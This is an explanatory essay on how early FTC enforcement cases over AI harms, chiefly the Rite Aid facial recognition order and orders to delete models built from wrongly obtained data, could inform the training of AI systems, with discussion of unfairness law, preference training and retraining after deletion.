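# What the first enforcement cases over AI harms can teach AI systems

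## How an enforcement case could become a lesson for an AI system

In an enforcement case, a public authority charges a firm with breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, has brought several over harms involving artificial intelligence (AI), most of them the first of their kind. Researchers in AI and law have begun to study whether legal material could help AI systems learn which conduct is wrong. For example, a shop might ask an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with software and other tools under little supervision, to set up face matching. Cameras at the door would compare visitors with photographs of people whom staff suspect of theft, and the system would send an alert whenever a visitor resembled one of them. What could the agent learn from past cases about whether and how to do this?

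The request looks ordinary, since shops may guard against theft. The danger is false alerts. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a man whom police wrongly arrested after a false face match, and a facial recognition pilot at New York's transit authority that went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100%. The closest precedent for the shop is the FTC's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. To use such an order, the agent or its developer would have to know which law the FTC applied and how much a settled case establishes.

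### Unfairness and deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It names no technology, and Congress deliberately kept it vague because, as the FTC (1980) explained in a policy statement, the legislators of 1914 thought any full list of unfair practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. They left it to the Commission to identify such practices, subject to court review. Much of the meaning of "unfair" is therefore found in decided cases, which is one reason to think an AI system could learn something from them that it would not learn from the statute.

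The 1980 statement also set out the test for unfairness, and Congress wrote its principles into the Act in 1994, according to a 2003 FTC speech. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) reproduces the wording, under which the FTC has no authority to call a practice unfair unless three conditions are all met.

The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. The injury is usually financial, but unwarranted risks to health and safety also count; hurt feelings ordinarily do not. According to a footnote in the FTC's statement, an injury may be substantial if it does a small harm to a large number of people. Consumers must also have no reasonable way to avoid the injury. The FTC accepted that some precautions that could prevent an injury, such as hiring an expert to test every product before buying it, may be too expensive to be practical. Finally, the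 benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh the injury. The FTC looks at net effects here, and also counts the burdens a remedy would place on society, including extra paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

A visitor whom a guard wrongly throws out of the shop has been harmed, though it is doubtful that embarrassment alone would count as "substantial injury". A visitor who does not know about the cameras can hardly avoid them. Less theft is a real benefit, but to weigh it the agent would need to know how many alerts are false and how many thefts the true ones prevent, and the shop may never have collected those figures. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) applies a formal version of the test to a simulated lender and concludes that even the meaning of "substantial injury" and "reasonably avoidable" remains largely unresolved for algorithmic lending.

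Deception has three elements, which the FTC (1983) set out in a second policy statement. There must be a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead; it must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances; and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC need not show that anyone was actually misled. But a seller is not liable for every odd misreading, and the statement's example is the few people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Where a firm targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. The FTC also judges the firm's dealings with the consumer as a whole, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. A shop sign that read "cameras for your safety" and left out the face matching could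 be a misleading omission if customers would have behaved differently had they known.

### From investigation to consent order

The FTC's investigations before a complaint are generally non-public, according to the overview of its powers that it revised in July 2025 (FTC, 2025). During these investigations, staff in consumer protection matters can compel documents, testimony and written answers through a civil investigative demand. The recipient may petition the Commission to narrow or quash the demand, and the Commission may ask a federal court to enforce it.

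If the Commission then has "reason to believe" that the firm broke the law, it may issue a complaint, which sets out the charges. It can also go straight to a federal court for an injunction. A firm that contests the complaint gets a trial before an administrative law judge and can appeal to the Commission, then to a federal court of appeals. A firm that settles signs a consent agreement, in which it admits no liability, gives up judicial review and accepts an order. The Commission normally puts the order out for thirty days of public comment before deciding whether to make it final. Once the order is final, each violation exposes the firm to a civil penalty.

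A consent order records what the FTC had reason to believe and the terms the firm accepted, usually without a judge having ruled on the facts. This difference has legal consequences for other firms. Once the Commission has found a practice unfair or deceptive in a litigated proceeding and issued a final order to stop it, it can seek penalties from other firms that knew of the finding and did the same thing. The FTC's overview ties that power to litigated proceedings and mentions no equivalent for settlements. For other firms, a consent order is a strong indication of how the agency reads Section 5, but an AI developer who treated it as a court's finding would be giving it too much weight.

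### Labels, raters and diffuse harm

In machine learning, a label is the correct answer that comes with an example. To build a spam filter, a programmer collects emails, has people mark each one as spam or not, and adjusts the filter until its guesses match the marks. The filter must then work on emails it has never processed. An enforcement case also provides an example, the conduct described in the complaint, and an outcome that can serve as its label. The outcome becomes an enforcement label when a learner treats it as a mark that the conduct was unlawful or harmful. A handful of these, each about a different practice, are sparse labels because they are too few to cover the range of conduct the learner must judge.

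Developers of current language models mostly rely on labels of another sort. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe the usual procedure: people and other AI systems evaluate a model's outputs against specifications that the developer has typically written, and the developer refines the model accordingly. Preference training is the form in which the judgement is a comparison. A rater reads two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every output a score. In the common version, if output A scores r(A) and output B scores r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

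1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means about an 88% chance. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

The scores can only reflect what raters knew when they chose. Suppose a rater compares two answers to the shop's request. Both get the cameras running, and the rater picks the one with cleaner code and clearer instructions. Nothing in either answer shows that a guard will stop a visitor three months later. The visitor isn't a user of the system, so feedback from satisfied users wouldn't reveal the problem either.

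This is diffuse harm, which spreads thinly over many people or appears late, so that no single interaction reveals it. In a hypothetical example, if face matching wrongly flags one visitor in 1,000, a reviewer who checks 100 random visits has about a 90% chance of finding no error. A chain of 200 shops with 1,000 daily visitors each would still produce 200 false alerts a day. Raji and colleagues report a similar real case, in which an algorithm in Michigan falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of the people accused went bankrupt and waited two years for the state to clear him. Anyone who read only one of those accusations would probably have taken it for an ordinary fraud finding.

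Raters need not discover such harms themselves if the developer's written specification describes what to mark down, but whoever writes it has to know which harms to include and how much detail to give. Kolt and colleagues point out that the guidance on a principle like "uphold fairness" in OpenAI's specification for its models consists of a few short scenarios.

An enforcement case can draw on much of the information that a rater lacks, because the FTC judges a practice rather than a single output. Its investigators can demand the records of every shop in a chain, add up the false alerts and interview the guards. The law also lets them count small harms to many people as one substantial injury. But they collect this information late, usually after people have been hurt.

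### Three routes from law to AI systems

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* surveys work that would build law into the design of AI systems, as distinct from regulating the firms that make them. Kolt and colleagues give several reasons for turning to law. One is legitimacy. Companies now write the specifications, often with little public input or scrutiny, whereas in a democracy public institutions make legal rules. Another is detail, because courts have had to apply legal rules to real disputes, and the results accumulate as precedent. They present law as a lower bound on acceptable behaviour, to be used alongside other alignment methods, and concede that it often reacts too slowly to new technology. They distinguish three routes to building law into AI systems.

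A developer could design an AI system to follow the legal rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules apply to software. The shop's agent would then follow the law that binds a human contractor installing the same cameras. An enforcement case would give the system an example of a breach. Some legal concepts, most obviously intent, are hard to apply to an AI system, and someone must also decide which country's law to use.

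Legal methods can guide reasoning when the rules don't settle a question. Lawyers compare the facts of a new situation with those of decided cases and ask which differences matter. A grocer differs from a pharmacy, but both may stop people because of a poor photograph. Even one good case can help a lot, because a comparison depends more on reasons and facts than on the number of cases. Researchers are already experimenting with collections of past decisions as a guide for AI systems, though Kolt and colleagues do not think current systems can yet make the normative judgements this requires.

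Legal concepts can also provide structure. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, limits an agent's authority and sometimes requires the agent to ask for clarification. Following this model, the shop's agent would ask the owner which person should review an alert before a guard acts on it. A fiduciary's duty of loyalty to the client would protect the visitor less, since the visitor is nobody's client, but the proposals that Kolt and colleagues cite also require the system to avoid wrongdoing while it serves its user.

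Enforcement records matter to AI systems mainly for their content and their reasoning. Few researchers have tested either use. Existing tests of whether AI systems comply with the law tend to cover narrow areas, such as the EU's data protection regulation.

### Four kinds of case

An FTC order binds a firm. How much of it carries over to an AI system depends on whose conduct the case was about, and cases over AI fall into four classes on that score:

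- (a) False claims about AI: a firm misstates what its AI product is or can do.
- (b) Careless use by a deployer: the organisation that puts a system to use, as distinct from its developer, fails to guard against foreseeable errors.
- (c) Wrongly obtained training data: a developer builds a model from data that it had no right to collect, keep or use in that way.
- (d) Harmful conduct by the system itself: what the system outputs or does is the source of the harm.

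In classes (a) to (c), people did the wrong, and the AI system was what they advertised, installed or built. Such a case becomes a lesson about an AI system's own behaviour only when the system takes over the human's job. Agents increasingly do this work, including writing sales copy, configuring cameras and gathering data. The agent in the shop does the job that a careless deployer's staff once did, so class (b) is the relevant one. Class (d) is the only class in which the label applies directly to the sort of thing that preference training shapes.

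An engineer would sort these cases differently. Raji and colleagues grouped 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 by how the technology failed: the task was impossible, the engineering was bad, the system broke down after deployment, or someone misdescribed what it could do. The last group corresponds to class (a), but the others do not match the legal classes neatly, because a legal case depends on who is legally responsible for the failure. One defective face matcher could lead to a case against the vendor for overselling it and another against the shop for using it blindly. A dataset that filed both under "face matching, unlawful" would omit what each was responsible for, which is the part worth learning.

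It has become harder to separate (a) from (d). In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this with the agency's earlier AI initiatives, which mostly concerned claims about capabilities. Although the proposal concerns outputs, the offence would still be the company's, because it led customers to expect accuracy and did not tell them about the steering. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*, written after the comment period closed on 31 July, reports that the FTC had not finalised the proposal and had no test for telling a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake. A learner that received only the outputs as examples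 could not tell them apart either.

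## The Rite Aid order on facial recognition

From October 2012 to July 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face matching to identify suspected shoplifters, according to a news digest by the US National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA). The system ran in hundreds of stores. On 19 December 2023, the FTC (2023) filed a complaint against Rite Aid in a federal court in Pennsylvania, together with a settlement the company had already signed. The following account of the company's conduct therefore consists of allegations. In its statement on the settlement, Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition.

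### How the system worked

Rite Aid kept a database of "persons of interest", mostly people it believed had stolen or tried to steal from a store. Each entry held a picture and, if known, the person's name, year of birth and what they had supposedly done. Employees took the pictures from security cameras or with their phones, and sometimes photographed a driving licence or a video monitor. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". It collected at least tens of thousands of entries and generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

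Two outside vendors supplied the matching software. It compared visitors' faces with the pictures in the database and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, store employees received an alert on their phones. The alert showed both pictures and an instruction but generally left out the score, so an employee could not tell a strong match from a marginal one. For most entries the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Other instructions told staff to observe the visitor, escort a patient to the pharmacy or call 911. Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct.

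Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system, and it instructed employees not to reveal it to customers or the media. That secrecy is relevant to whether customers could reasonably have avoided the harm.

### False matches and what followed them

Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded thousands of false matches, even though they made no record of most alerts. The FTC inferred many more from geography. In those months, the system produced over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the store that had added the picture. Distance alone is weak evidence, because shoplifters can travel, but over 2,000 alerts came so soon before or after an alert for the same picture in a distant city that one person could not plausibly have caused both. A single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores in five days, and employees asked some of the people it flagged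 to leave.

Staff at a store in the Bronx, New York, uploaded another picture on 16 May 2020. By July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and it was always "Bad Match". The FTC said this picture accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts in the period, which implies that the system sent employees more than 20,000 alerts in at most eleven weeks.

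None of these figures is an error rate, which Rite Aid could not calculate because it did not collect data on how many alerts were correct. The outcomes that employees did record are a poor substitute, because an employee who notices an obvious mistake may be more likely to record an outcome than one who notices nothing wrong.

Employees who acted on false alerts followed customers around the store, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or coworkers, turned them away without their medicines, or called the police. In one case, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Her mother told Rite Aid that she had missed work because her daughter was so distraught. In another, they called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave after the system matched her with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

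Emotional harm alone ordinarily doesn't count as substantial injury, so it matters that the FTC listed searches, lost access to medicine and the risk of wrongful arrest as well as humiliation. The FTC addressed the third condition, the weighing of benefits, in one sentence saying that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the harms. The complaint does not estimate how much theft the system prevented. Rite Aid could have challenged the FTC on this point at a trial.

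### The evidence on race and sex

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in plurality-White areas, where White people are the largest single group, but about 60% of the stores that used face matching were outside those areas. Customers in Black, Asian and Latino neighbourhoods were therefore more likely to walk past one of these cameras.

The evidence that the system made more mistakes about Black, Asian, Latino and women customers is indirect. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian areas than in plurality-White areas, and for entries with typically feminine names than for those with typically masculine names. Alerts with low scores were more often false. The FTC concluded from this, and from the known weaknesses of many commercial face matchers, that these customers were especially likely to suffer harm.

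In its press release, the FTC said without qualification that the technology was more likely to generate false positives in Black and Asian communities than in White ones. That gap may well have been real, but Rite Aid had never measured it, and the complaint supports it only as an inference. The complaint gives no false-match rate for either kind of area, and a neighbourhood's racial makeup does not establish the race of the person the camera recorded. For Latino customers, the complaint also offers no comparison of scores, so that claim rests mainly on where Rite Aid put the cameras.

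### The five alleged failures

In the first count, the FTC charged that Rite Aid used face matching without taking reasonable steps to address the risk that false alerts would harm people. The FTC listed five things the company had failed to do.

Rite Aid had not assessed the risks of facial recognition. After a pilot, an internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". The company did not consider what a false match could do to a customer, although it instructed employees to call the police. It also did not consider whether its policy of favouring "urban" stores and stores along public transport routes would expose some groups more than others.

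Rite Aid also did not test the system's accuracy before using it. It did not ask its first vendor for accuracy results, and the contract expressly disclaimed accuracy. Rite Aid could have measured the error rate during the pilot but did not. When it later changed vendors, it already had reason to know about the false matches, yet it again obtained no evidence of accuracy. The second vendor's alerts warned employees that a match was only "probable".

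Rite Aid had sensible written rules on image quality and regularly broke them. Pictures were supposed to have even lighting and show both ears, with glasses off and a neutral expression. An employee told a vendor that most pictures from the face-matching cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night. An executive complained that one picture had already caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day it was uploaded. The picture's entry included an instruction to contact the police.

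Staff were supposed to receive one to two hours of training, but Rite Aid almost never checked that they had. The materials covered how to use the website and add pictures, with little on the possibility that a match could be wrong. As a result, when employees received an alert with instructions to observe a visitor and provide customer service, they more often recorded asking the person to leave than observing them.

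The last failure was in monitoring. The first vendor's system could not record what happened after an alert. The second vendor's could, and company policy required employees to record every outcome, but they skipped about two thirds of them. Employees were also supposed to call out the suspect's name before asking anyone to leave. By July 2020 most database entries had no name, and employees had recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of a nameless entry. Pictures that kept producing errors stayed in the database. One from a store near Seattle set off hundreds of alerts, fewer than a tenth of them in or near Seattle, and employees marked the match as bad in over three quarters of the outcomes they recorded.

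The FTC did not say which of these failures would have been enough on its own. A retailer that tested its software carefully but did not train its staff would have to guess how the agency would treat it, and so would an AI agent that had learned from this case.

### What the order requires

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops, pharmacies and online stores for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had used in the system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. It also had to tell other firms that had received this material to delete it. The order does not require a payment.

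Most of the remaining terms govern the future use of any automated system that uses biometric information for security or surveillance, including voices and ways of walking as well as faces. Rite Aid could have returned to face matching after the ban if it had first assessed the risks in writing and tested the system under conditions close to real use. The tests had to measure how often the system was wrong and whether this varied with race, sex, age or disability. Employees had to document whether each output was wrong, and their annual training had to cover automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine. Every month Rite Aid had to review the pictures and remove any that had caused two or more wrong outputs. Under that rule, Rite Aid would probably have removed the Bronx picture after a few weeks, if employees had recorded its errors.

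The order also required Rite Aid to post clear notices about any such system and to notify in writing each person it added to a database, giving the reason and instructions for getting a copy of the picture. The company also had to give written notice to anyone it took potentially harmful action against because of an alert. Both written notice requirements have exceptions for safety and for the nature of the incident. If a customer complained, the company had to confirm receipt within seven days and answer within another thirty, stating whether the alert had been wrong.

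Finally, the order requires Rite Aid to stop using a system in two situations. The company may not use a system without "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the outputs are likely to be accurate. It must also shut a system down if it has reason to believe that errors could cause people substantial injury, discrimination or severe distress, and changes to the programme do not substantially and promptly remove the risk.

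The order sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, and "likely to be accurate" can mean very different things. Suppose that a store has 1,000 visitors, one of whom is in the database, and that the software catches that person but also wrongly flags one of the other 999. It has classified 99.9% of the visitors correctly, but half of its alerts are false. The order's definition of an inaccurate output covers both missed and false matches, so it does not settle which percentage counts. For the wrongly flagged customer, the share of false alerts is clearly more relevant.

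### The separate charge over data security

The second count concerns data security, not face matching. In 2010 Rite Aid settled FTC charges that it had failed to protect the medical and financial information of customers and employees. The company accepted an order to run an information security programme, which had to include checks on outside firms that received personal information.

According to the 2023 complaint, Rite Aid had given such information to over 420 outside firms since 2017. Many times it vetted them by phone or in meetings instead of in writing, kept no proper records, or left security requirements out of their contracts. Two independent assessors had warned it about some of these problems. The FTC charged the breach of the 2010 order as a separate unfair practice, so recording the case under a single enforcement label combines two kinds of conduct.

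The new order requires an independent assessor to review Rite Aid's information security every two years, but it requires no such assessor for biometric systems. The company would have tested and reviewed those systems itself and reported to its own board, although the FTC could demand its records.

### What the settlement decided

Rite Aid admitted only the facts needed to give the court jurisdiction and neither admitted nor denied the other allegations. The judge's findings in the FTC order cover jurisdiction, the charges and the settlement terms. No court weighed evidence about the alerts or ruled that the five failures amounted to unfairness.

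The charge was about a deployer's procedures, which puts the case in class (b) of the previous section. Rite Aid and its subsidiary were the only defendants, so the case leaves open what duties the vendors had. It also leaves open whether a retailer that took every reasonable precaution would be liable for the remaining errors. A temporary ban on one company does not make face matching in shops unlawful for others.

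### Is the order a baseline?

The Commission voted 3–0 to approve the complaint and settlement. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya On FTC v. Rite Aid Corporation*, Bedoya (2023) called the order "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like". In his view, Section 5 requires any company that automates important decisions about people to take reasonable measures against foreseeable harm, and he gave examples from hiring, housing advertisements and student loans.

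Law firms passed this on to their clients. Cooley described the case as the FTC's first action over "algorithmic unfairness" and as a roadmap for compliance. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* extended its guidance to hiring, advertising and pricing. But Bedoya said in 2024, in *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya*, that the settlement had received "too little attention".

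Bedoya's original statement also gives reasons for caution. He wrote that companies that break the law with such systems in future should be ready to accept an independent assessor, which this order does not require for face matching. He called the settlement the strongest possible given the evidence and the law, which is weaker than calling it the right standard. He also denied that it endorsed biometric surveillance in shops, and saw a powerful argument that some decisions should not be automated at all. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, takes a similar view in *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, which holds that facial recognition surveillance can be harmful in any context. If that is right, a company could follow every term of the order and still hurt people.

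In August 2026, the FTC announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims, according to *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, an article by Free Press, a campaign group that opposes the move. These claims challenge policies that are neutral on their face but discriminatory in effect. The announcement makes it doubtful that today's FTC would insist on the parts of the order about race and sex. It affects the charge less, because the first count concerns harm from false matches and never mentions race. The agency could bring that count again on the same facts without the demographic evidence.

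### The courts and the bankruptcies

Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy on 15 October 2023, two months before the complaint, so two courts had to approve the settlement. The bankruptcy court in New Jersey approved it on 23 January 2024. Judge Kelley Hodge signed the order in Pennsylvania on 23 February, and it went on the court's record three days later. On 5 March the FTC (2024) replaced its 2010 order with the new terms, so the five-year ban runs until about March 2029. The agency's web page for the court case, FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Rite Aid Corporation*, still lists the case as "Pending" and refers to a "proposed order", so a program that collected case outcomes from such pages would get this one wrong.

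Rite Aid closed all its stores with more than three years of the ban left, so it never ran face matching under the order's rules on testing, notice and complaints. The company used its first bankruptcy to cut its debt by $2 billion and close hundreds of locations, according to Financier Worldwide's *Rite Aid files for second bankruptcy* (2025), and filed again in May 2025. It had closed its last store by 6 October 2025, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Bankrupt Rite Aid Closes Last of its Brick-and-Mortar Stores* (2025), and had sold pharmacy assets from more than 1,000 stores to CVS, Walgreens and other competitors. The order's term is twenty years and it binds Rite Aid's successors, but it is unclear whether a competitor that bought pharmacy assets counts as one.

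## Orders to delete models built on wrongly obtained data

Rite Aid had to delete any models derived from its shoppers' photos, a remedy that the FTC first used in 2019. Lawyers use the terms "algorithmic disgorgement" and "model deletion" for an order to delete models or algorithms that a firm built from wrongly obtained data. Most of these orders come from class (c), the cases about training data.

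A firm that deleted only the data would keep much of what it had gained, because a trained model runs without its training data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* calls a model's functions "a legacy of the information they consumed".

### The first order, and two firms that kept their algorithms

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on Facebook users through an app. In November 2019 the FTC ordered it to delete the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came from the data "in whole or in part". *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, an overview of the remedy by the law firm Mintz, calls this a settlement, but the FTC announced it as an opinion and order. The later orders against Everalbum, Kurbo and Rite Aid were all settlements.

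Earlier that year, the FTC had let two much larger firms keep their technology. *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) describes both settlements, which the Commission approved 3–2 over Chopra's dissent. Google and its subsidiary YouTube had illegally obtained data on children. They paid a civil penalty but kept the algorithms they had improved with the data, and by Chopra's analysis they still gained more than they paid. Facebook also kept its facial recognition technology, which it had used in ways that violated an earlier FTC order. *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data* (Weil, 2021) reports that other FTC orders had required firms to delete data but let them keep the resulting algorithms.

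### Everalbum

From 2015, a San Francisco company called Everalbum ran Ever, an app that stored people's photos and sorted them into albums. About 12 million people installed it. The FTC's *Complaint* charged the company with deceiving users about two things, face recognition and the deletion of photos.

In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature called "Friends", which grouped a user's photos by the faces in them. The company turned it on for everyone who used the mobile app and gave them no way to turn it off. In May 2018 it began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union whether they wanted face recognition, and disabled the feature until they said yes. Users elsewhere got the same choice only in April 2019. But in July 2018 the company began telling all users, on a help page, "When face recognition is turned on, you are letting us know that it's ok". This was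 untrue for most users, because they had no setting to change. When they did get a choice, about a quarter of the roughly 300,000 people who answered turned face recognition off.

Chopra pointed out that Texas, Illinois and Washington had passed laws on facial recognition and biometric data. Everalbum took more care with people in those states, so the Americans it deceived were those in states without such laws.

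The deletion charge was simpler. About 36,000 people had deactivated their accounts since January 2017. Everalbum warned them in the app that they would permanently lose access to their photos, and the last button they pressed read "DELETE". It also told several customers who asked that deactivation would permanently delete everything in the account. But it kept the photos and videos from all of the deactivated accounts until at least October 2019.

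Meanwhile, Everalbum was developing its own face recognition software. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it compiled four training datasets that combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public collections. It tested the software built from the first two datasets, then discarded it. When it compiled the third in June 2018, it left out users in the European Union and the three states with biometric laws, then sent the resulting software to a US government institute that compares the accuracy of such products. For the fourth, it used only the photos of people who had agreed to face recognition in the app. Everalbum used the software built from this last dataset in Ever and in the products of Paravision, its brand for business customers, which sold face recognition for security, access control and payments.

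The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum thirty days to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It had ninety days to delete the face embeddings (lists of numbers that software computes from a face) of every user who had not expressly consented to them, and to delete its "Affected Work Product", which the order defines as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" collected from users of the Ever app. The company had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Before training face recognition on users' images in future, it would have to explain its purposes to them separately from the privacy policy and get their express consent.

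Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the charges and paid nothing. The FTC had no power to seek a penalty for a first deception of this kind. Chopra regretted the lack of one but welcomed the deletion of the models as "an important course correction" after the Google and Facebook settlements. The Commission voted four to none to make the order final in May 2021, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

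### Which models the order covered

Chopra described the models as ones that the company had enhanced with "improperly obtained photos", but the order defines them more broadly, as any models that Everalbum developed with the biometric information of Ever users, whether or not those users had consented. The fourth dataset therefore falls under the definition, even though everyone whose photos were used in it had agreed to face recognition. The order makes an exception for face embeddings where the user consented, but it makes no such exception for models.

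A reasonable argument for including the fourth dataset is that users who accepted a pop-up request to let Ever use facial recognition to make albums "of you and your friends" had not obviously agreed to help build a security product for sale to other companies. But the FTC did not charge this as a deception. Its two counts concern what Everalbum told users about the feature and about deletion, not training. The photos in the deletion count probably contributed little to the models, because the company's scripts skipped deactivated accounts.

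The deletion order is thus a poor guide to which of the four datasets were unlawful. It does not show whether the fourth dataset, the most careful, would have been acceptable on its own. An AI agent compiling a training set could still learn from the complaint that it should compare each planned use of a photo with what the company had told the photo's owner.

### Later orders

In March 2022 the FTC reused the Everalbum definition almost word for word in a case about Kurbo, a weight-management programme for children run by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC said the companies had collected children's data without notifying parents and getting their consent, as US children's privacy law requires. The order required them to delete, within ninety days, any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with this data. They could keep the data itself where parents later agreed. The order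 also included a civil penalty because the companies had violated a specific children's privacy rule.

Orders against the home security camera maker Ring and the education platform Edmodo followed in 2023, and one against the antivirus company Avast in 2024. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend included all three, along with Rite Aid's, in a list that Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, reproduced in September 2025. Mintz's overview, written shortly after the Rite Aid settlement, includes Edmodo but not Ring. Because there are so few orders, one omission matters, and anyone who compiled them as enforcement labels would have to read the orders instead of relying on a summary.

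In January 2025 the FTC finalized orders against several data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal data. One order was against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which sold records of where people had been. FTC (2025) alleged that Gravy had sold lists of people who visited healthcare facilities and places of worship. The companies had to delete their historic location data and any "data products" developed from it. Hunton's *FTC finalizes orders against data brokers over sensitive location data* also describes this requirement. "Data products" could include a model, but it could equally mean a list of people who visited a clinic.

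The clearest recent order to destroy a model came from South Korea in the same month. The payment company Kakao Pay sent the data of 40 million users to Alipay without their consent, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. Alipay used the data to build a model that scored customers on whether they would have enough money for their purchases in Apple's App Store. The country's privacy regulator, the PIPC, fined Kakao Pay and Apple and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reports that Kakao Pay challenged the sanctions against it in court and lost in June 2026. That judgment did not concern the order against Alipay.

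The FTC has since settled a similar case without requiring the companies to delete data or models. The settlement, announced on 30 March 2026, was with the dating site OkCupid and its sister company Match Group Americas. In 2014 OkCupid had given users' photos and demographic data to Clarifai, which used them to train face recognition, although OkCupid's privacy policy promised otherwise. As in the Everalbum case, people gave their photos to an app for one purpose, and a developer trained face recognition on them for another. The FTC order only forbids the companies to misrepresent their privacy practices and requires them to file reports and keep records.

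On the day of the announcement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people view deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though all options remained open. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) add that the agency's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either. But the FTC has not abandoned deletion altogether. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, an education technology provider accepted a final FTC order in 2026 that requires it to delete data within ninety days.

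Clarifai deleted the OkCupid data anyway, including 3 million photos, and certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April 2026. It told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted the models trained on the photos. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Trahan said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place", and a spokesman for the agency dismissed the issue as a Democratic invention.

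### Taking data back out of a model

An order like Everalbum's requires the firm to delete the model but does not forbid it to build another from data it may lawfully use. A firm that still wants a product has to build that replacement, and the cost depends largely on decisions it made before the first training run.

Suppose a developer has trained a face matcher on 1,000,000 photos and then finds that 20,000 of them, or 2%, came from people it had misled. The most reliable solution is to delete the model and train a new one from scratch on the other 980,000. The 20,000 photos then have no influence on the new model, as long as the developer reuses nothing from the old one. But the developer has to repeat about 98% of the original work to remove 2% of the data.

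A developer who expects such trouble can divide the million photos into 20 parts, called shards, of 50,000 each. It trains one model on each shard and combines the 20 results, for instance by averaging their match scores. Each photo then affects only one of the 20 models, which is easier to replace than a model trained on all the photos. But a model trained on 50,000 photos will usually be less accurate than one trained on a million, and averaging may not make up the difference.

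Whether sharding helps depends on where the tainted photos are. If the developer scattered them at random, each shard contains about 1,000 of them, and the developer must retrain all 20 models. Even with only 100 tainted photos in the million, the developer would probably have to retrain all 20. The chance that a given shard contains none would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and the chance that every shard contains at least one would be nearly 90%.

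If the developer had kept the 20,000 photos together in one shard, it would need to retrain only that shard's model, on the remaining 30,000 clean photos. That is about 3% of the work of training on all 980,000. But to do this, the developer must sort the photos in advance by something that predicts a later legal problem, such as their source, the user's location or the exact consent the user gave. Everalbum had some of this information, since it selected photos by location and consent when it compiled its datasets.

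The words "in whole or in part" could undo this saving. The developer could argue that 19 of its 20 models never used a tainted photo. The FTC could answer that customers use one face matcher, and that the developer built it partly from tainted photos. On that reading, the developer would have to delete the entire system. It could presumably assemble a new one from the 19 clean models, unless it had used the tainted photos in some other way, for example to decide how much weight each model should get. The Everalbum order does not define "model", so it does not settle the argument.

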